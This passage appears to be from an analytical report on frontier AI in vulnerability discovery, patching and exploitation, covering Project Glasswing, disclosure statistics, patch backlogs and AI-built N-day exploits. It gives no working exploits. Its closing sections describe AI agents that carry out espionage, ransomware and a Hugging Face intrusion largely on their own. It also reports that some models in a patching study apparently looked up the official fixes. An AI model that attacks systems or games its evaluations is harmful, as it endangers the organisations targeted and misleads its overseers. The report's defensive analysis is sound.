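Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models. Independent bug hunters, whom software makers pay for each valid report, didn't get Mythos Preview either. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was similarly vetting users of its own cyber models.

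IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new sectors, and estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

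In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in one test, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 at the lowest level of vetted access and none at the middle level.

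### What Anthropic and its partners found

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. In October, the company said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities from April to July, and its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, The Hacker News reports.

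Outsiders can't check most of this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published worldwide in 2026 up to early November, fewer than the number of flaws the partners say they found in four months. Most of the partners' findings must therefore have no public record, because the companies either fixed the flaws quietly or haven't disclosed them yet.

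The open-source results are easier to examine. By May, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those serious candidates. About nine in ten were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

By 2 November there were 37,966 candidate flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Glasswing* that reviewers had checked 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and found 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic's definition of "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix.

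VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is less impressed. It has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. It also notes that the number of candidates marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck argues that other people found and fixed those flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If that is the main reason for the increase, other people could find at least 4% of what Anthropic's models found, and many of those people probably had weaker tools.

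Some companies reported their own results to Anthropic by May:

- Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.
- Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.
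- Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.
- Microsoft expected the number of patches it releases to keep growing for some time.

Mozilla's comparison is the most useful of these because it used the frontier model and Opus 4.6, which is about two months older, on the same program. Opus 4.6 searched first, so some of the easier flaws were already gone when the frontier model searched. But Anthropic doesn't report how much Mozilla spent on each search, and a larger search would have found more flaws with either model.

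### How Mosk measured the effect of access

A company may disclose more flaws because it has Mythos, or because public models have improved and more people are looking. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to separate these causes using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms with access to Mythos to the change over the same period at firms without it. The second change is used to estimate what would have happened at the first group of firms without Mythos.

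The study covers 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, from the international CVE list and China's national database. The firms with access are the 12 launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could never have joined. Mosk compared the six months before the launch with the six months after.

A simple version of the calculation compares the average number of flaws disclosed each month. The Glasswing firms went from 29.2 per firm to 115.5, and the Chinese firms went from a combined 157 to 193.

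effect of access = (115.5 / 29.2) ÷ (193 / 157) ≈ 3.2

On this measure, access roughly tripled disclosures, but Microsoft and Google account for much of the increase. Mosk's main estimate, which weights each Glasswing firm about equally, is an increase of about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The estimate stays between about 100% and 140% when any single firm is left out. Mosk also tested a false launch date one year earlier and found no effect.

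Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which let an attacker do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of memory-safety flaws nearly doubled. So did disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, which fuzzers usually can't detect. Older tools running on more machines therefore couldn't have found all of the additional flaws.

The flaws also seem to be new discoveries. A software maker usually reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed a flaw, and publishes the details later. The median time between reserving the number and publishing the details fell from 75 days to 22. It would have risen if the makers had been publishing a backlog of old reports.

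Large software makers fixed flaws as quickly after getting a frontier model as before. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and records when it tells the maker. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. They include only fixed and disclosed flaws, so they can't show whether the number of unfixed flaws was growing.

Results varied a lot between firms. The table gives the average number of flaws disclosed per month.

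| Firm | Access to Mythos | Jan 2024–Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Launch partner | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Launch partner | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | Launch partner | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Launch partner | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a named partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Not a named partner | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |
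| Tenda (routers) | Barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Oracle's increase was proportionally larger than Google's. Oracle may have been one of the 40 unnamed organisations at the launch, or it may have joined in June with other members whose names Anthropic didn't publish. Anthropic wrote in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, but didn't say which model Oracle used.

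### Who found the extra flaws

If Mythos caused the increase directly, the firms' own security teams should have found most of the extra flaws. The number they found rose eightfold, from about 4 per firm each month to 32, but reports from outsiders rose by more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54. Mosk could not identify who found the rest.

Some of these outsiders may have had Mythos, since a Google researcher who reports a flaw in Microsoft's software counts as an outsider. But reports from individuals with no stated employer also tripled, from 11 to 33 per firm each month, and Mosk says that independent researchers could use only public models. The headline estimate therefore includes many flaws that people probably found without Mythos. The rise in individuals' reports also suggests that public models, or more people searching, can greatly increase the number of flaws found.

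Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had reported flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, after adjusting for earlier differences. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Mosk attributes this to researchers moving to code where they didn't have to compete with a company's own frontier model.

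That would spread some of Glasswing's benefit to firms without access. But the shift was small in absolute terms. Even a researcher who had mostly worked on Glasswing code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of that decline may have begun before the launch. The Glasswing firms still had enough outside help, since researchers who had no credits in 2024 reported about four times as many flaws to them as before.

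### Whether attackers exploited fewer flaws

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in the Glasswing firms' software within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

Extra disclosures alone could produce most of this fall. The 13 firms used to disclose about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months of publication. Doubling the disclosures would halve the exploited share without preventing any attacks. The measured fall is somewhat more than half, but it has a wide margin of error, from about 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, so extra disclosures could account for all of it.

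Mosk recognises this and also estimates the number of exploited flaws. The comparison group here is 26 large firms, including Oracle, Intel and SAP. It excludes Chinese firms because attacks on their products usually take months to come to light. The number did not change, and Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution. This result is also imprecise. For flaws exploited within three months, the margin of error runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The result covers only flaws published in the first two months after the launch.

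The zero-day result has the same problem. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones. But a company often learns of a zero-day by detecting an attack, while it finds other flaws by reading code. If it reads much more code, zero-days become a smaller share of what it discloses, even if attackers have as many as before.

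Finding flaws before attackers do should eventually reduce the number of zero-days. Mosk found no reduction, but it may be too early to see one. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month in total, which makes a change harder to detect.

The claim in the paper's abstract is stronger: frontier AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. That is true in the sense that nobody is known to have been attacking the extra flaws. But the extra fixes made users safer only if attackers would otherwise have found and used some of those flaws, and the data can't yet show whether they would have.

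The extra flaws did look useful to attackers. A standard system for predicting exploitation rated them about as dangerous as earlier flaws, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they gain most from. If so, the number of exploited flaws may not stay steady, because AI that builds attacks would increase that capacity.

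### What the comparison firms had instead

The firms without Mythos still had access to other AI. Chinese companies could use models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai, and the large non-Chinese firms could buy public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mosk's study is therefore the closest available measure of what a frontier model adds over weaker AI, which is more useful to know than what it adds over no AI.

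Even so, the Glasswing firms had advantages besides their model. Anthropic picked companies that make some of the world's most widely used software, and most of them already had large security teams. Anthropic also gave them free credits, and members shared the instructions and scaffolds that worked best. With the same support, a cheaper model might have achieved a good part of the increase.

The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison group. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for 43% of their flaws. In public records from before the launch, the Chinese firms' own staff were credited with finding only 0.2% of their flaws, compared with 13% at the Glasswing firms. A Chinese company that used DeepSeek to find hundreds of flaws and fixed them without disclosing them would hardly appear in the data. Mosk found no sign that China's disclosure rules or habits changed around the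 launch, but many discoveries could go unreported even under the existing rules and habits.

Access increased disclosures by about 40%, instead of 120%, when the comparison is with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Part of the difference comes from timing. Mosk had to end this comparison in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in those early months. Some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that had Mythos from the start, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it was.

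Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February to everyone except excluded firms such as the Chinese ones, may also explain some of the increase. When Mosk adds a separate effect from February, the increase attributed to Mythos drops to about 63%, and the release of Opus 4.6 is associated with an increase of 57%. That 57% probably includes some of Mythos's results, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March. In a version of the analysis that gives large firms more weight, nearly all of the increase is attributed to Mythos. Opus 4.6 may therefore have contributed a lot or very little.

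Disclosures also don't show how secure the software became. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Windows or Chrome, so doubling the number found could remove a large share of them or hardly any. Mosk can see when a company released a fix but not when its customers installed it.

None of these results suggests that firms with weaker AI fell behind attackers. If they had, exploited flaws at the 26 comparison firms should have risen relative to those at the Glasswing firms, and Mosk found no such change. But attackers didn't have Mythos in those months either, so the study doesn't show what would happen if attackers had a frontier model and defenders didn't.

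### Results with mixed and cheaper models

Several companies used more than one model over the same period. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The company used Mythos Preview, the public Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the increase can't be credited to Mythos alone. About 30% of the bug reports were false, though that share fell as the company gave the models more information about its products.

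Microsoft built a system that combines several frontier models with distilled models, which are smaller and trained to imitate larger ones. The system found 16 new vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. Microsoft didn't separate the contributions of the large and small models.

The best example involving a model without restricted access comes from Anthropic. Business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after the company launched Claude Security, a scanning product. Anthropic concedes, against its own interest in selling Mythos, that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Opus 4.7 was well behind Mythos Preview in this kind of work but was still among the strongest public models, so the example is little evidence of what the cheapest ones can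 do.

Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results are hard to reconcile with that claim. His complaint that Anthropic withholds the details is stronger, because nobody outside the companies can examine most of the 129,000 vulnerabilities.

Better access didn't always produce better results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Anthropic later started a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. Of 34 published reports it sent to curl, the maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. Cornelißen notes that the service had sent various projects nearly 5,000 reports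 without human checks, as their maintainers had requested.

Cisco, which took part in Glasswing, reached a similar view. It warned other companies in published guidance that frontier models produce so many convincing but false claims that their output is worthless until someone reviews it. Its researchers got better results when they made the models write claims in a checkable form and then test those claims, Axios reports. A company can build that kind of check around a cheap model too.

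## How fast flaws are fixed and patches installed

The large software makers in Project Glasswing found many more flaws in 2026 and still fixed them about as quickly as before. They have paid security teams and can send updates straight to their users. Much other software depends on volunteers to write the fixes and on hospitals, councils and small firms to install them. For these people, finding flaws faster can simply mean a longer list of fixes to write or install.

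### Reports waiting for a fix

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. It knew of 97 that the maintainers had patched, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. People who find a flaw customarily give developers 90 days before publishing it, and most of these reports were newer than that. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Maintainers were also already overloaded with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches. By then, Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

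Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws already patched, out of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. It will probably rise as maintainers patch the other 455.

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
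| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws that had been patched doubled.

Nearly two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of the backlog consists of false alarms that need no fix. Many of the reports are also recent, and maintainers had at least replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports.

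*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a much lower figure of 217 fixes, which VulnCheck got by counting the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger probably misses many fixes, because VulnCheck itself traced about twice that many CVEs to Anthropic. Even on Anthropic's higher count, seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch.

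Anthropic is also short of people to check reports before they go out. Poireault reports that in October the company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its scanning service for open-source projects leaves that checking to the maintainers.

Flaws are fixed much faster when a company owns the code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 20 times as many flaws as maintainers were known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by the same date. The two sets of flaws may have differed in difficulty, but Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to who does the fixing. A company can change its own code at once, while an outsider has to report the flaw to a volunteer and wait.

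### Whether AI-written patches work

If maintainers don't have time to write patches, AI models could write them. The largest public test of this comes from 1Password, which makes password managers. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* describes how the company's researchers, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

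The flaws were in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and three other open-source programs. The programs' developers disclosed them between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers picked flaws whose official fix touched several files, functions or routes through the code. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does.

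Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw. The researchers varied the instructions and how the model worked. In some attempts the model had only one try at a patch, in others it could test its patch and try again, and in others it could explore freely. Some instructions contained deliberate mistakes about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it, as a hurried bug report might. The researchers threw out 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

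1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results, which the company revised in October.

| What the patch did | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left the program's behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

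The researchers had expected more than 67% in the first row. The patches in the second row often made a program reject valid input along with malicious input. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place, so an attacker who found another route could still exploit it. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that 17% of the patches fixed the underlying flaw robustly.

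The models' success rate was just 31% even when they got only vetted guidance, and it fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. A mistake in triage can therefore halve the chance of a good patch.

An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, a clean patch costs about $9.50 in model fees, but there are about three bad patches for every clean one, and somebody has to check them all. 1Password didn't measure the cost of checking, but at the $150 per check in the earlier example, it would be close to $600 per clean patch.

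#### How far the result carries

The study probably understates how well AI patches an ordinary flaw. The six flaws were deliberately hard, and success varied a lot from one to another. After publication, critics also told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. The models graded most of the patches themselves, each reviewing its own work and the other's, and people looked at disagreements.

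The systems in DARPA's 2025 final did better, patching four fifths of the planted flaws they found, though those flaws were mostly simpler and the organisers judged patches by testing them.

Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, says that "generating fixes was never the bottleneck". The hard part, it says, is telling the right people about thousands of flaws without alerting attackers. Its post *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a programme that has taken in more than 40,000 findings since June and produced over 2,000 patches. The post doesn't report how many of those patches an independent reviewer would accept.

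Both models in 1Password's study were among the strongest available to outsiders at the time, so access to a frontier model did not by itself solve patching. The study included no cheaper model, so it can't show how much worse one would do. Anthropic responded that checking patches has fallen behind writing them. It recommends testing whether attacks still work on the patched program, rather than relying on a model to read the patch, and leaving the final decision to experts. A test that replays known attacks is ordinary software, and a maintainer can use it no matter which model wrote the patch.

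### How quickly attackers use a fix

A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when it reaches users.

Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a newly patched flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis, Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch.

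The mean time to exploit is now reportedly minus seven days, according to a reader's comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) that cites Mandiant's annual report. This figure is second-hand. A negative mean shows that zero-days make up a large part of what attackers use, but patches can still arrive in time to matter. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its disclosure and another 16 days after, the mean is minus seven days, yet quick patching would still stop every attack on the second flaw.

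#### Tests with Anthropic's models

In a controlled test, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six of the company's models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into working exploits in about 12 hours. It finished the first in under an hour, when Mozilla's release containing that fix was still 18 days away. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits.

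Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows private, so attackers must work from the finished program. Mythos Preview still built eight exploits from 21 Windows fixes, at about $2,000 each, while Opus 4.8 built none. Xiao and colleagues switched off the models' safeguards and tested the Firefox component outside the full browser. They also note that attackers need time for other tasks, such as finding targets and avoiding detection.

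In June, one restricted model was far ahead of the public models at this work, but by October an open-weight model could do some of it.

#### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3. The model had access only to what an outsider could see, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

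A first attempt cost much more. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release, which should make similar attacks harder.

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed against it. Ament and colleagues warn that an attack might succeed with a stronger open-weight model or better instructions. At the time, they were expecting the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which anyone has been able to download since early November.

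This result weakens the idea that defenders are safe when attackers have only models behind the frontier. It also gives little reason to buy a frontier model, because Mozilla had already found and fixed the published flaws. Its users were exposed because the fixes had not yet shipped. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping fixes sooner, or keeping them private until they are ready to ship.

#### When a rumour is enough

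Keeping a fix private works only if nobody talks about it. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described a flaw that had no public patch yet. According to Schneier, Madhavapeddy knew only roughly what the flaw was about, but his own AI agents found a way to exploit it.

Open-source developers usually handle serious flaws under an embargo, in which a small group agrees to stay silent until everyone has a patch ready. The programmer Simon Willison commented that this practice appears incompatible with flaws being rediscovered so quickly. A careless remark in a chat room used to reveal little, because a stranger would still have had to search the code for weeks to find the flaw.

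This is one expert's account of one flaw, and Madhavapeddy knows how to direct such a search better than most criminals do. If the result is typical, long embargoes become riskier, but a maintainer who hears a vague report can also find the flaw quickly. According to the same commenter on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy was using Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and would have liked access through Project Glasswing. He proposed that other maintainers develop fixes in private, release continuously and filter out malicious traffic before it reaches vulnerable software.

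### Getting the patch onto machines

Exploited flaws were the most common way into organisations in Verizon's 2026 data breach report, according to Hive Security (2026). They accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Some were zero-days, but others had patches that the victims hadn't installed.

Organisations are slow to install patches even when attackers are already using a flaw. Verizon's 2025 report found that, over the year, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of exploited flaws in VPNs and other equipment at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

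The number of fixes is growing. In one November week covered by CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, Atlassian, whose project management software many companies use, fixed 318 flaws, and Google fixed 204 in Chrome. One update can fix a hundred flaws, so an administrator's work depends more on how many updates there are, and how much testing each needs, than on how many flaws they fix.

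Some fixes never reach the people who need them. Chainguard found many flaws that developers had already fixed in the newest version of a program, sometimes years ago, without publishing a CVE. Companies still run the old versions, and their scanners don't flag these flaws because the scanners look for CVEs. Upgrading would solve the problem, but for those who can't upgrade yet, Chainguard writes patches for the old versions, since the original developers usually won't.

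#### Deciding what to patch first

Nobody can install every patch at once, and attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. From 2021, its directive BOD 22-01 gave federal agencies a fixed deadline for patching each one.

CISA replaced that system on 10 June 2026 with BOD 26-04, as *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports. Urgency now depends on four things:

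- whether outsiders can reach the machine
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue
- whether attackers can automate the exploit
- how much damage a successful attack would do

The change makes sense if attackers need only hours to exploit a flaw. A flaw enters the catalogue after someone has used it, which may be too late for a server on the open internet, but an agency can know in advance which of its servers are exposed.

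Forecasts of which flaws attackers will manage to exploit are less reliable. Microsoft had rated exploitation unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. In most cases it only crashed the machine, but it gained full control through one flaw for which Microsoft had rated exploitation unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do. A frontier model could improve such ratings, and a vendor or government agency could run it once for everybody, so a hospital that uses the ratings wouldn't need its own model.

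#### Faster releases and automatic updates

Software makers have started to shorten the patch gap. For the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from public fix to release was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Google also updates Chrome every week. Microsoft still ships most Windows patches on the second Tuesday of the month but releases the most urgent ones at other times. Some of its patches don't require a restart.

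A release helps only those who install it, and automatic updates handle most installations for ordinary users. The program regularly checks its maker's server for a newer version. If it finds one, it downloads the update and verifies a digital signature, which proves that the update came from the maker and that nobody has altered it. It then installs the update, often at the next restart. Makers usually send an update to a small share of machines first and continue only if those machines keep working.

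Automatic updates don't need AI, and they protect people who have never heard of the flaw, but they take time. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Firefox downloads updates in the background, but someone who never closes the browser keeps using the old version.

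Companies have a good reason to delay installing patches. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A slower rollout would have limited the damage. When attackers needed a month to exploit a patch, testing it for a week added almost no risk. If they need two days, the same week of testing leaves most machines exposed for five days. Automatic tests and the ability to undo an update quickly can shorten the wait, and neither requires a frontier model.

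### Organisations that can't patch quickly

Murphy and Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate about attackers and defenders mostly describes companies like Google. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

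Neglecting patches may have been a reasonable gamble, because until recently a skilled person had to do much of the work of an attack, and there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. As an invented example, suppose an attack on a small firm costs $5,000 in labour and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $20,000. The attacker can expect to bring in only $2,000, less than the attack costs, and so leaves the firm alone. If AI reduces the cost to $500, that firm and thousands like it become worth attacking, even though their defences haven't changed.

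AI also lets attackers exploit new patches sooner. Murphy and Stone conclude that these organisations will need to be faster than the best defenders are today. They expect most of these organisations to spend more only after an attack has hurt them. A company also seldom pays the full cost when criminals steal its customers' data, which weakens its reason to act early.

The argument is incomplete because labour is not the only limit on attackers. Murphy and Stone mention the fear of arrest, and criminals also have to collect and launder the money. These limits may hold back a wave of attacks on small targets even when exploits are nearly free, but they offer little protection against a government that wants to disrupt a power grid.

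Some organisations can't patch quickly even if they want to. A factory may stop its control system for maintenance only at set times, and a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve an update. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's NCSC, expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old systems on a large scale by 2028, according to *Policy Pulse*.

While the hospital waits for an update, it can take the scanner off the internet, separate it from the office network and block traffic that would trigger a known flaw. Australia's new rules for critical infrastructure similarly require critical systems to be separated from others. Anthropic also recommends secure default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logs, partly because they help even when a patch is late.

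Smaller firms can leave some patching to their suppliers. A company that uses Google's email service instead of running its own mail server no longer has to patch one. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the large firms' spending on security benefits customers this way, though they note that many of those customers also run software of their own. For a firm that relies on suppliers, their access to a frontier model matters more than its own.

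### How many days each improvement removes

The measured times above allow a rough estimate of which improvements matter most. Suppose an attacker starts work when a fix becomes visible. Then:

days of exposure = days until release + days until installation − days needed to build an exploit

If the answer is negative, the patch arrives first and the exposure is zero.

Suppose a fix takes 19 days to release, the median for the Firefox fixes, and an exploit takes two days to build, the most time Epoch AI allowed GLM-5.3. An organisation that installs the update after seven days, like most devices in Windows Autopatch, is exposed for 19 + 7 − 2 = 24 days. One that takes 90 days, in line with Moody's three months, is exposed for 107 days. The figures come from different products, so the example illustrates the method and doesn't describe any real organisation.

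| Improvement | Days removed, quick organisation | Days removed, slow organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Maker ships fixes within 7 days | 12 | 12 |
| Maker hides the fix until release | 19 | 19 |
| Organisation installs within 1 day | 6 | 89 |
| Maker hides the fix and organisation installs within 1 day | 24 (all) | 107 (all) |
| Attackers need 30 days instead of 2 | 24 (all) | 28 |
| Maintainers write the fix a week sooner | 0 | 0 |

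The best improvement depends on where the delay is. The quick organisation gains most from changes that only the software maker can make. The slow one can remove more than 80% of its exposure by installing updates promptly.

The fifth row shows what would happen if criminals lost access to models as good as GLM-5.3. The quick organisation would be safe from this kind of attack, but the slow one would still be exposed for 79 days. WannaCry spread in much the same way in 2017, infecting machines whose owners had had nearly two months to patch them.

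The zeros in the last row apply only to the patch gap. Writing a fix sooner helps if an attacker has already found the flaw independently, because it shortens the time when no patch exists. A better model may help a lot at that stage. Once the fix is public, the remaining delay comes from release schedules, testing and restarts.

The example overstates the benefit of secrecy. It assumes that nobody learns of a hidden fix before release, but Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that a rumour could prompt attackers to start work early. It also assumes that attackers will target everyone they can reach, which has not been true of small organisations so far.

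## Case reports of AI-assisted attacks and of the tools defenders used

So far, the main evidence about what attackers do with AI comes from reports of individual attacks. In some cases, a model carried out most of the attack. A few victims have also described the tools they used in response.

### Attacks in which AI did most of the work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. It published an account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the model automated 80–90% of the intrusion work, and the targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reported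 that Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

The attackers used a frontier model on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could detect them and shut them out. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have seen their requests. Published cases therefore probably over-represent attackers who use hosted models. The figure of 30 counts targets, not successful break-ins. The estimate of how much the model did is Anthropic's own, and the report embarrassed the company but also advertised its model and security team.

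Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed reports of misuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that attackers mostly use language models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages, and rarely use them for new kinds of attack. They also mention two more serious cases from July 2026. One, called JadePuffer, was the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. In the other, someone used an open-source scaffold to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. The paper doesn't identify the model in either case, so neither shows whether attackers needed a frontier model.

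### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public download, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes the intruder as an AI agent that got in through the system for processing uploaded datasets. The agent collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. It gained access to some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had altered public models or datasets.

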